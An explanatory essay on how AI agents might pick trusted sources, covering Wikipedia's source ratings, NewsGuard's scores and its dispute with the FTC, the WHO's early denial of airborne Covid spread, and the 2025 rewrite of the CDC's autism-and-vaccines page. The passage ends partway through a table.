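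Wikipedia editors complain about old ratings. In September 2024, an editor called Levivich wrote that some entries had gone five or ten years without discussion, and that the page had become a list of "approved and unapproved sources". He suggested requiring three discussions within the last five or ten years, each with at least five participants. The age of a rating matters for an AI agent because a newspaper can change owners, lay off its fact-checkers or improve while its rating stays the same.

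Other editors replied that a lack of discussion often means a rating is working and deleting old entries would only restart the same arguments. Levivich dropped the idea within two days. After another discussion that year, editors split the long table into several pages, according to Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Instructions* page.

As a partial remedy for outdated ratings, an entry normally gets a "stale" mark after four calendar years without a noticeboard discussion. Editors are still told to assume the old rating holds unless they have reason to think circumstances have changed. A person can follow the link and judge whether a discussion from 2011 still applies, but a filter that imports only the rating would treat a 2011 rating the same as one from last week.

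Editors can act quickly when a source causes an obvious problem. By early February 2026 they had declared Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, unreliable. Later that month they blacklisted archive.today, which stores copies of web pages, after the site took part in a cyberattack and altered some of its copies. They began removing Wikipedia's links to it, which numbered about 695,000. Editors have a less clear reason to open a discussion when a source gets slightly worse every year.

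## NewsGuard's ratings and the US Federal Trade Commission

Wikipedia's volunteers rate sources mainly for one another, whereas NewsGuard sells its ratings. Two veteran journalists, Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, founded the company in 2018. By February 2026 it had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The company filed that complaint against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Unlike Wikipedia, NewsGuard depends on paying customers, so a government that dislikes its ratings can put pressure on those customers.

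### Nine criteria and 100 points

A NewsGuard analyst checks each site against nine criteria. The site either passes a criterion and gets all its points or fails and gets none. These are the weights NewsGuard has long used:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
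| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Identifies who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors and gives information about them | 5 |

The publisher can respond to the findings before NewsGuard publishes them. Senior staff check the score and the "Nutrition Label", a written explanation with examples from the site and any relevant comments from the publisher. By NewsGuard's count, more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. A site can gain 17.5 points by naming its owners, managers and authors, without changing its reporting.

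A site that fails only NewsGuard's first criterion, by repeatedly publishing falsehoods, still scores 78, while an accurate site that fails all four disclosure criteria scores 75. A site that keeps publishing falsehoods will usually also fail on responsible reporting and corrections, which would bring it down to 47.5. But a developer who is building an allowlist and mainly cares about false claims should filter on the first criterion instead of the total score.

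### Who buys the ratings

Individual subscribers see a score next to links in their search results and social media feeds. Advertisers and their agencies use the ratings to keep ads off sites that could embarrass them. An average automated campaign runs on about 44,000 sites, too many to check by hand. NewsGuard reported that in 2019 the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, which the Kremlin controls. NewsGuard and the measurement company Comscore estimated that $2.6 billion of advertising a year goes to untrustworthy sites by accident, though NewsGuard has an interest in a high estimate because it sells ratings to advertisers.

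Technology companies can license NewsGuard's ratings and its database of known false claims. Microsoft is the best-known AI licensee, and its Bing chatbot used NewsGuard's data in 2023. In February 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced that Microsoft, after he wrote to the company, had disavowed support for NewsGuard's media literacy programme, which is separate from the ratings. AI companies seldom disclose which ratings their products use, so outsiders can't tell how many answers NewsGuard's scores affect today.

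### Whether the ratings are arbitrary

In 2023 Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly, which suggests that the ratings are not arbitrary. They then combined the six sets into one covering 11,520 domains.

A politically balanced group of ordinary people also rates sources much as experts do. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 1,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 websites, including mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published fabricated news. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did. But when Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

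That number is less impressive than it looks, because the sites were of such different kinds. Suppose that half the sites on a list are reputable and average 80 points, and the other half are terrible and average 20. Two raters agree on which half each site belongs to, but within each half their scores vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the raters is

variance between the halves / total variance = 30² / (30² + 10²) = 900 / 1,000 = 0.90

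These raters' scores would have a correlation of 0.90 even if the raters did not agree at all about which reputable sites are better. A high correlation is good evidence that raters can recognise a fabricated news site, but weak evidence that a site scoring 85 is better than one scoring 75.

Agreement among raters also doesn't prove accuracy, because they can share a mistake. If all of them took ten points off conservative sites for their politics, they would agree just as closely as before. They may also rely on the same fact-checks and reputations, or mark down sites they don't know. When Pennycook and Rand excluded people who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sites from bad, so unfamiliarity had been lowering the scores of bad sites. Marking down unfamiliar sites helps against fabricated news, but it also penalizes honest new sites and so entrenches the authority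 of established ones.

NewsGuard answers the charge of political bias by noting that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos, but it picked these pairs itself. It also points out that, within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of favouring them. Both groups could be wrong, but criticism from two sides doesn't show that a rating is right. Checking a random sample of claims with the outlets' names removed would be a better test of both NewsGuard's ratings and Wikipedia's list.

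Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025 because the ratings were protected editorial opinion. The ruling makes NewsGuard's scores hard to challenge in court, whether or not they are accurate.

### A demand for documents and a condition on a merger

In November 2024, FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly in violation of antitrust law. He became chairman in January 2025, and on 20 May the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It contained 31 requests for material going back to the company's founding, including the documents behind its ratings, its financial records and the names of its customers. NewsGuard eventually handed over about 41,000 pages.

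Meanwhile the advertising group Omnicom was seeking approval to buy its rival Interpublic. They were the third and fourth largest companies in media buying, or buying advertising space for clients, and together they would be the largest. In June 2025 the FTC proposed to approve the deal if Omnicom stopped directing clients' spending according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints.

Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, objected that this would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. It sent the FTC a 14-page comment that named NewsGuard more than a dozen times. The final order of 26 September 2025 defined political viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard says in its complaint that the FTC removed the political wording, but the final text, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Gives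 Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*, kept that wording and expanded on it.

Under the order, Omnicom can still take these factors into account when a client tells it to. Before, an agency could apply NewsGuard's ratings to all its clients' campaigns by default. Now each client has to know about the ratings and either ask for them or buy them directly, and many probably won't.

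### The lawsuit, the settlements and the appeal

In January 2026 FTC staff narrowed the demand, accepting that NewsGuard had satisfied 26 of the 31 requests but still asking which businesses used its ratings and how it had developed them. NewsGuard petitioned the commission to quash the demand and, on 6 February, sued the FTC and Ferguson in federal court. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, represents NewsGuard. Ferguson rejected the petition in March in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*.

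On 15 April the FTC and eight states sued three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and announced settlements with all of them the same day. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) gives the terms for WPP's media-buying business. For ten years, the business may not use "exclusion lists, inclusion lists" or ratings to place ads in the United States if they are based on political viewpoints, the truth of news reporting, or journalistic standards set by a third party. It may still avoid fraudulent content and use a list that a client expressly requests, but it may not offer that list to another client. It must also report to the FTC how often each publisher appears on clients' politically based exclusion lists.

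A day later the FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The agency told the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made matters worse, since more of its potential customers were now under the same restriction.

Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have protected it while the case continued. She found that the company had not shown harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. NewsGuard may apply again, but it appealed immediately and in May asked the appeals court to move quickly (Perlman, 2026, *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked*). The FTC later settled with Havas, which gave it similar orders covering all of what it calls the "Big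 Six" US advertising agencies. One commissioner voted for the Havas settlement and the other took no part.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on 6 October 2026. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reported that NewsGuard still wanted the court to block the Omnicom restriction. The judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

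### The FTC's argument: competitors agreed on whom to avoid

Any advertiser can refuse to buy space on a website it dislikes. But competing advertising agencies that agree on which websites to refuse may be breaking antitrust law, because they are supposed to compete for clients. Without an agreement, one agency could offer cheap space on sites its rivals avoided, and clients could decide whether the saving was worth the risk.

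The FTC alleges that the agencies gave up this kind of competition. According to its complaint, as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC* (2026), they worked through two trade associations to set a common "brand safety floor". Sites that carried "misinformation" fell below it and risked losing advertising from all the agencies at once. EMARKETER's *FTC settles with Publicis, WPP, and Dentsu* reports that the FTC says the agencies used data from NewsGuard and similar firms to identify these sites. A shared rating, even an unbiased one, can make collusion easier because competitors don't have to negotiate over each site.

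Free speech is not a complete defence for the agencies. Steptoe's *antitrust market power and first amendment issues* quotes a Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution protects the freedom to publish but not the "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing".

On this view, the demand to NewsGuard was an ordinary step in a large investigation. Ferguson pointed out that it was one of 17, that another recipient had faced 29 requests covering the same years, and that some recipients didn't rate news. The FTC often asks for customer lists in antitrust cases, and NewsGuard faced no penalty for refusing unless a court ordered it to comply. The FTC also had a reason to attach a condition to the Omnicom merger, because combining two of the biggest agencies would leave fewer companies that had to agree.

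The agencies settled before trial, so no court has tested the evidence of collusion, and WPP admitted nothing. The WPP order also goes further than the alleged offence. It forbids agreements with other agencies to avoid publishers, but it also stops WPP from relying on lists of publishers to avoid even when it acts alone, which would normally be legal. The FTC could reply that companies accused of collusion often have to accept limits on otherwise lawful conduct so that they can't quietly resume colluding. If all six agencies adopted the same rating by default, the same sites would lose their advertising even without an agreement.

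### NewsGuard's argument: the government is punishing an opinion

NewsGuard argues that its ratings are journalism, that the First Amendment protects them even if they are biased, and that the FTC attacked the company because Ferguson disagreed with the ratings. It relies on *NRA v. Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court unanimously held in 2024 that officials can't coerce a group's business partners to suppress the group's speech. NewsGuard sees the restrictions on advertising agencies as this kind of coercion.

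Much of NewsGuard's evidence comes from Ferguson's own statements. Before becoming chairman, he called for an investigation and said NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". In an April 2025 interview, he described how regulators can impose costly investigations until the easiest response is to "Do what we say". The passage NewsGuard quotes from that interview is about regulators in general, so it is weaker evidence than his remarks about the company. Ferguson replies that officials routinely announce their enforcement priorities and that he was concerned about illegal boycotts.

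The first version of the FTC's Omnicom order did not clearly cover NewsGuard. Newsmax asked the FTC to close that gap, and the final version did so by treating judgements about journalistic standards as political. NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools. That makes it an unlikely centre of a conspiracy, though a small supplier could still provide the list that larger companies share.

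Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog and another target of the same investigation, has done better in court. It had reported that ads were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on Elon Musk's X. In August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand to the group, ruling that it was probably retaliation. The FTC appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case in April 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*.

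NewsGuard has had more trouble proving harm. Its complaint mentions a long-standing client that decided not to renew because of "recent developments", and legal costs of nearly 30% of its revenue from brand-safety services. In court, its lawyer put those costs at more than 30% of total revenue, a much bigger claim, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. He also told Friedrich that the company had cut back its reports on domestic misinformation and now covered only foreign campaigns. Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had not alleged any change in its speech.

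The agencies may have colluded, and the FTC may still have written the remedy to hurt NewsGuard, which its chairman disliked. Courts may never decide whether it did. Public Knowledge's *Is Free Speech the New Price of Merger Approval from the FTC?* points out that such orders are technically voluntary, so outsiders probably lack standing to challenge them. The agencies gave up their own right to object in order to settle or to complete a merger.

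None of these orders covers an AI company that uses NewsGuard's ratings to choose sources, but such a company could still come under pressure. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple and called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". A company that received that letter might drop the ratings to avoid trouble, even if it thought they improved its answers.

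### "Suppression of accuracy" in AI

On 7 July 2026 the FTC also published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which could apply directly to how AI companies choose sources. The draft concerns how section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, applies to companies that market AI systems.

President Trump had asked for such a statement in a December 2025 executive order. The order gave the FTC 90 days, so the draft came almost four months late. Trump also wanted the agency to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. His administration was thinking mainly of state laws against algorithmic discrimination, which it said could force models to give false answers.

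The policy has a reasonable consumer protection argument behind it. If a company advertises accurate answers but secretly trains its model to sacrifice accuracy for some other goal, its customers aren't getting what they paid for. They can't easily detect this, since a distorted answer can be as fluent as an accurate one.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as accurate. In the advertising orders, the FTC classed views about the veracity of news reporting as political viewpoints, but it might have to make such judgements itself to show that a company had suppressed accuracy. It could avoid most of this problem by asking only whether the company did what it had told its customers it would do, but ordinary deception law already covers that, so a new policy would hardly be needed.

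A second objection concerns free speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies have First Amendment rights when they select and arrange content. An AI company could claim the same protection for its choice of sources, although courts haven't settled how far that protection extends to a model's answers. That protection wouldn't cover false advertising about how the product works.

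The attempt to override state laws is also doubtful. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to apply the law but doesn't have the force of a statute or regulation. A state could keep enforcing its own law and leave a court to decide whether the two conflict.

The public comment period closed on 31 July, and the docket showed 40 comments late that month. The FTC had apparently not adopted a final version of the statement by early December, so it remains a proposal, although Section 5 itself already applies.

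### A developer with an undisclosed preference

Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer can therefore prefer some sources without breaking the law, and its legal risk depends mostly on what it tells users. No court has applied the test to an AI agent's source list, so the last column below is a judgement about how the test would probably apply.

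| What the developer does | What users are told | Risk of a deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| Limits a neurology tool to two sites | The names of both sites | Low |
| Ranks highly rated news sites first | Nothing about ranking | Uncertain |
| Ranks highly rated news sites first | "We treat all sources equally" | High |
| Favours publishers that pay for placement | "We pick the most reliable sources" | High |

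The second row describes the most common situation and the hardest to judge. Reasonable users know that every search tool ranks its results, but they may not expect an assistant to leave out a newspaper because an outside company gave it 55 points. Whether the omission matters could depend on the question. A user who asks what the papers are saying about an election cares which newspapers the assistant skipped, while one asking about a tax deadline probably doesn't.

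A developer's motive could matter in practice even where the legal test doesn't require one. Suppose a company uses NewsGuard's scores to avoid false health claims, and a conservative site disappears from its answers as a result. A suspicious regulator might see suppression in what the company considers quality control. Internal documents could show the company's motive, but they are the kind the FTC demanded from NewsGuard, and producing them is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong.

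Publishing the source list and the rule for using it would remove most of the deception risk, because users could hardly claim that the company had misled them about it. It would also help publishers find mistakes and ask for corrections. But a published list gives a hostile official or an excluded publisher a clear target, as NewsGuard's published scores did. A developer could reduce that risk by letting users switch the list off or choose another. The FTC's advertising orders similarly let agencies use a list when the client has asked for it.

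## When health agencies are the standard of truth, from the WHO in 2020 to the CDC in 2025

A developer who doesn't want to judge medical sources one by one can trust official health agencies instead. OpenAI's sample allowlist for the semaglutide question largely follows this approach. It includes the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency.

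Both agencies give sound advice on most questions. But in March 2020 the WHO denied that Covid-19 was airborne, and it didn't fully correct itself until the end of 2021. In November 2025 political appointees had a CDC page rewritten to cast doubt on vaccines. An agent restricted to either site could have repeated that site's error with a citation that few people would question.

### How the WHO came to deny airborne spread

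On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spreads mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which are too heavy to hang in the air. People could protect themselves from droplets by keeping a metre apart and washing their hands, but if the virus also floated in smaller particles, called aerosols, they needed ventilation and better masks as well.

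The WHO drew the line between droplets and aerosols at a diameter of 5 micrometres, or 5 thousandths of a millimetre. That was far too low. In still air, a small ball of water falls at a speed of

v = ρgd² / 18η

where d is its diameter, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity and η the viscosity of air. A 5-micrometre particle falls about 0.76 millimetres a second, so it takes 33 minutes to reach the floor from a height of 1.5 metres. A particle twice as wide takes about eight minutes, and one of 100 micrometres takes about five seconds. Many of the particles that the WHO called droplets could therefore drift across a room.

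Outbreaks also suggested that the virus was airborne. On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Washington State rehearsed together, one of them with symptoms. Investigators later counted 52 confirmed or probable cases among the other 60. Large droplets could hardly have reached so many people, but the singers had also sat close together and shared snacks, so this outbreak alone didn't prove airborne spread.

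Lewis (2022) investigated the delay for *Nature* in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*. According to Medical Brief's summary of the article, the aerosol physicist Lidia Morawska began contacting colleagues about the danger of airborne spread in March 2020. On 1 April her group emailed two leaders of the WHO's Covid response. Two days later it presented its evidence by video to the agency's emergencies staff and infection-control advisers. The evidence included cases of people infected from more than a metre away.

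The advisers weren't persuaded, and they had some reasons. Covid-19 seemed to spread much less readily than measles, the textbook airborne disease, and hospitals were already short of the tight-fitting masks that airborne diseases require. Those reasons could justify saying that nobody knew yet, but not the word "FACT" in capital letters, because the WHO had treated a lack of proof for airborne spread as proof against it.

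In July 2020 Morawska and Donald Milton published an open letter supported by 239 scientists. Three days later the WHO conceded that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. According to Nation Dates NZ (2024), it first publicly acknowledged the importance of airborne transmission that October and added it to its official document on how Covid-19 spreads in December 2021, 21 months after the post. Soumya Swaminathan, who had been the agency's chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the WHO should have acknowledged airborne transmission much earlier, given the evidence available at the time.

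An agent restricted to the WHO's site in April 2020 would have told a care home manager that opening the windows didn't matter much. An agent with access to the open web could have found Morawska's warnings, but it would also have found posts claiming that 5G phone masts spread the virus. It would have had to tell a correct challenge to the WHO from thousands of worthless ones.

### YouTube and Facebook apply the same rule

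Social media companies had that problem on a huge scale and also turned to the health authorities. In April 2020 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that anything contrary to WHO recommendations would violate the company's policy. YouTube's written rule, published that May, banned medical claims about Covid-19 that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. Facebook removed specific claims that health authorities had rejected and that it considered likely to cause physical harm.

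YouTube's rule made no allowance for disagreement between the authorities, and they disagreed about masks. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings for the general public on 3 April, but the WHO didn't advise governments to encourage them until 5 June. For the first two weeks of the written policy, an American doctor could hardly discuss masks without contradicting one of the two. Read literally, the rule also prohibited videos warning that the virus was airborne, though it isn't clear that YouTube ever removed one for that reason.

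Facebook's best-known mistake was its ban on claims that Covid-19 was man-made. It began removing them on 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and others. On 30 March, the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses about the virus's origin remained open. Facebook kept the ban until 26 May, so for eight weeks it enforced more certainty than the head of the WHO had expressed. Copying an authority's position adds a further delay, because the company has to notice when the authority changes it.

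The companies later dropped most of these rules. In June 2023 Meta, Facebook's owner, limited its ban to countries where a Covid emergency was still in force. YouTube retired its remaining Covid-specific rules in December 2024. In September 2025 it told Congress that it would allow the return of creators whose channels it had terminated for repeatedly breaking Covid or election rules that no longer applied.

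The case for the rule is that most of what it caught was false and some was dangerous. In Iran, hundreds of people died in early 2020 after drinking methanol, many because of a rumour that alcohol protected against the virus. By August 2021 YouTube had removed more than a million videos with dangerous coronavirus information, such as false cures or claims that the pandemic was a hoax. Meta removed 27 million posts from Facebook and Instagram between March 2020 and July 2022, too many for any company to ask an epidemiologist about each one.

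Meta restored 1.3 million of those posts, about 5%, after appeals. That figure covers only cases in which Meta had misapplied its own rule and somebody complained, so it excludes true posts that broke the rule. Such posts were probably a tiny share of the total, but they would cluster on the questions where the authorities were wrong, which is where readers most needed them.

It is also hard to say how much harm the removals prevented. YouTube said that most of the videos it removes, across all subjects, have fewer than ten views. David Broniatowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that Facebook had removed a good deal of anti-vaccine material, but overall engagement with such material did not fall below the earlier trend. People who wanted it found it elsewhere on the site. An allowlist is more effective in this respect, because an AI agent restricted to one can't look for a removed post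 in another Facebook group.

### How quickly reviews and guidelines go out of date

The WHO had to revise its advice during a pandemic, when research moved unusually fast. Ordinary medical advice goes out of date more slowly, and researchers have measured how quickly this happens.

A systematic review is a paper that collects and weighs all the studies on one question. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 of them and looked for signals that they needed updating. A signal could be new evidence of harm, or new data that changed the statistical significance of the main result or altered the size of the effect by at least half. Half the reviews had a signal within 5.5 years and 23% within two years. In 7%, the signal had already appeared by the day of publication.

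If reviews go out of date at a steady rate, the share that are still current after t years is

share current = 2^(−t/5.5)

This gives 78% after two years, close to the 77% that Shojania and colleagues observed, and 28% after ten.

Guidelines last about as long. Paul Shekelle and colleagues (2001) examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team couldn't decide about the last. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years and a tenth after 3.6 years, and advised reassessing them every three years. Both estimates are rough because they are based on only 17 guidelines.

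Later studies counted individual recommendations, which is more useful for an agent that retrieves a paragraph rather than a whole guideline. Laura Martínez García and colleagues (2014) checked 113 recommendations from Spanish guidelines and judged 22% of them outdated after four years. Mark Neuman and colleagues (2014) traced 619 of the strongest recommendations from two US heart associations into the next edition of each guideline. The associations had kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9% and omitted the rest. An outdated guideline is therefore still mostly right, but it is hard to know which tenth has changed.

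### The CDC page changes on 19 November 2025

Until that date, the CDC said on its autism and vaccines page that studies had found no link between the two. The revised page began with "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim", followed by a statement that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, had made the change without input from the relevant agency staff. Koda reported for CNN that the appointees acted at the direction of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist. Kennedy soon confirmed to The New York Times that he had given the instruction. According to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*, a paediatrician in Austin was so surprised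 that she wondered whether someone had hacked the site.

The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed, with an asterisk. According to a footnote, HHS had kept it only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair was Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician. KFF Health News reported that he had cast the deciding committee vote for Kennedy's confirmation after securing a promise that the CDC would keep such statements on its website.

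HHS said it was bringing the site into line with "gold standard, evidence-based science" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The full defence is in the rewritten page, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*. It relies on the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish, and it treats vaccines for infants separately from the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

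HHS has a point about how the CDC had summarised the evidence on infant vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the US government, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. A federal review in 2021 found no new studies that would change that conclusion. The evidence against a link is much stronger for MMR, and the CDC's old page hadn't made the difference clear.

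The rewritten page goes much further, though, by stating that no studies support the claim that infant vaccines don't cause autism. In 2013 Frank DeStefano of the CDC and colleagues compared 256 autistic children with 752 others. They added up the antigens, the substances that trigger an immune response, in all the vaccines each child had received by age two. The autistic children had not received more antigens than the others.

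The charge that authorities ignored contrary studies conflicts with the page's own account. The page describes a study that found three times the risk of parent-reported autism among children vaccinated against hepatitis B as newborns. It then explains that federal reviewers examined this study and judged the evidence insufficient.

For MMR, HHS concedes that the official reviews found no association, with a high strength of evidence, but objects that observational studies can't prove anything about causes. No study of any kind can show that a risk is exactly zero. It can show that any risk must be very small. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study of more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism, and notes that HHS left it out of the new page's discussion of MMR. The vaccinated children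 had 0.93 times the risk of the unvaccinated ones (95% interval 0.85 to 1.02). At the top of that interval, vaccination would raise the risk by 2%. Since about 1% of the children had autism, this would mean

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or one extra case for every 5,000 vaccinated children. The best estimate was that there were no extra cases at all.

HHS also uses a second Danish study, from 2025, which examined the aluminium in vaccines given to 1.2 million children and found no increase in autism. The new page acknowledges that the study found no raised risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, then cites a supplementary analysis in which Asperger's syndrome was 67% more common per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. The study covered 50 conditions. At the usual 5% threshold, that many comparisons would produce two or three significant results by chance, and dividing the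 children by birth year produces more. A single raised figure of this kind is a reason to do another study, but hardly a reason to overturn the main result.

HHS would reject the word "capture" and say it was correcting a stale consensus. An agent can't tell which description is right from a web address alone, but the way the page changed is more informative. The WHO revised its advice after new research and a long public challenge from specialists, whereas HHS bypassed the CDC's own specialists and mostly cited reviews that were between four and 34 years old. Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism by August 2026, more than a year into his research on the causes of autism, according to Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*.

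The latest reported edit, in July 2026, changed only the footnote, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). The note no longer mentions Cassidy and now begins "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism". Cassidy called the edit a sign of good faith and agreed to support the nominee to lead the CDC, but said the page was still wrong and would frighten some parents out of vaccinating their children. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, objected to the new footnote because researchers know a great deal about the causes, which are primarily genetic.

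The page therefore contradicts itself, with a heading that denies a link and text that leaves the possibility open. Just after the change, other pages on the CDC's site still reported no link, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025). An agent restricted to cdc.gov could have given either answer, depending on which passage its search retrieved.

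### Doctors' groups and states set up rival authorities

Several states had begun looking for alternatives before the page changed. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to coordinate their vaccine advice, based on the recommendations of national medical organisations (State of Oregon, *West Coast Health Alliance*). *State vaccine recommendations* lists ten north-eastern states and New York City as members of a similar body, the Northeast Public Health Collaborative. A new California law lets the state base its guidance on independent medical organisations instead of the CDC's advisory committee, which the California governor's office (2025) called "increasingly politicized".

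The split widened on 5 January 2026, when the CDC's acting director cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which the agency recommends vaccinating every child. Steier's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* explains that the change bypassed the advisory committee, which traditionally reviews the science and votes in public. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) responded with its own schedule, which covers 18 diseases, and asked a court to block the federal one, according to *Pediatric group breaks with CDC's revised vaccine schedule* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Twelve other national health organisations endorsed the AAP's schedule, AJMC reported.

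KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026) counted 28 states, including Washington, DC, that had departed from federal advice on at least some childhood vaccines by 20 January, up from 22 in September. They included every state with a Democratic governor and four with Republican governors. KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026) put the count at 30 in March and reported that a court had ruled against HHS over its appointments to the advisory committee and the new members' votes. The administration planned to appeal. On 10 August, President Trump ordered a further reduction in the recommended vaccines.

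A developer who wants an AI agent to rely on official health advice now has to choose which official source it follows. A parent in Oregon and a parent in a state that follows the CDC can ask the same question about a baby's next vaccination and get different official answers. Using the guidance of the user's state would respect local policy, but the agent's medical advice would then depend largely on which party won the last election for governor.

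Switching from the CDC to the AAP doesn't remove the risk of capture either. Kennedy accuses the AAP of a conflict of interest because vaccine manufacturers donate to it. The accusation is a good reason to apply the same checks to the AAP as to the CDC, but a poor reason to reject the AAP's advice on autism, which agrees with the independent research.

### Nobody has published a before-and-after test of AI assistants

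The rewritten page created a natural experiment for AI assistants, because one of the world's most trusted health sites reversed its position overnight while the underlying evidence stayed the same. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the answers assistants gave parents before and after 19 November.

The closest study predates the change to the CDC's page. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions on subjects prone to misinformation, ten of them about vaccines, to five chatbots. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). That figure could serve as a rough baseline if someone repeated the questions, though the models have changed since then too. Wichita Liberty's *Updated*, a blog post written with research help from Claude, concluded that the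 CDC's original text had been accurate, but the author may have supplied that verdict, so the post is weak anecdotal evidence about the model.

The result of a proper test is hard to predict. A model trained before November 2025 would have learned from decades of research and thousands of pages rejecting a link. But most models in the experiment with invented facts favored government agencies over other sources, and an agent limited to official sites might have only the new text to cite.

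A useful test would change only a model's sources. Researchers could ask 100 questions in parents' own words and have each model answer from memory, from the live CDC site, from a copy of the site saved in October 2025 and from the open web. Physicians would then count the answers that suggested vaccines might cause autism. The materials exist, since a disability organisation's website still hosts what appears to be an older copy of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, with its references.

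### Snapshots, alerts and agreement between agencies

Saved copies could also protect an agent directly. If a curator stores dated snapshots of trusted pages and the agent reads only those, nobody at HHS can change its answers by editing a website. Volunteers took a similar approach with Restored CDC, a site built from copies of the agency's pages as they stood before the change of government in January 2025.

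The trouble is that the same protection blocks good corrections. A snapshot of the CDC page from October 2025 would still be right about autism today, but a snapshot of the WHO's advice from March 2020 would still deny airborne spread. The figures from Shojania and colleagues give an idea of the cost. Suppose a curator saves a set of up-to-date systematic reviews and renews every copy after T years, and the live versions always keep up with the evidence. Averaged over that period, the outdated share of the saved copies is

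1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT, with λ = ln 2 / 5.5 ≈ 0.126 a year

| Curator renews the snapshots every | Average share of outdated copies |
|---|---|
| Month | 0.5% |
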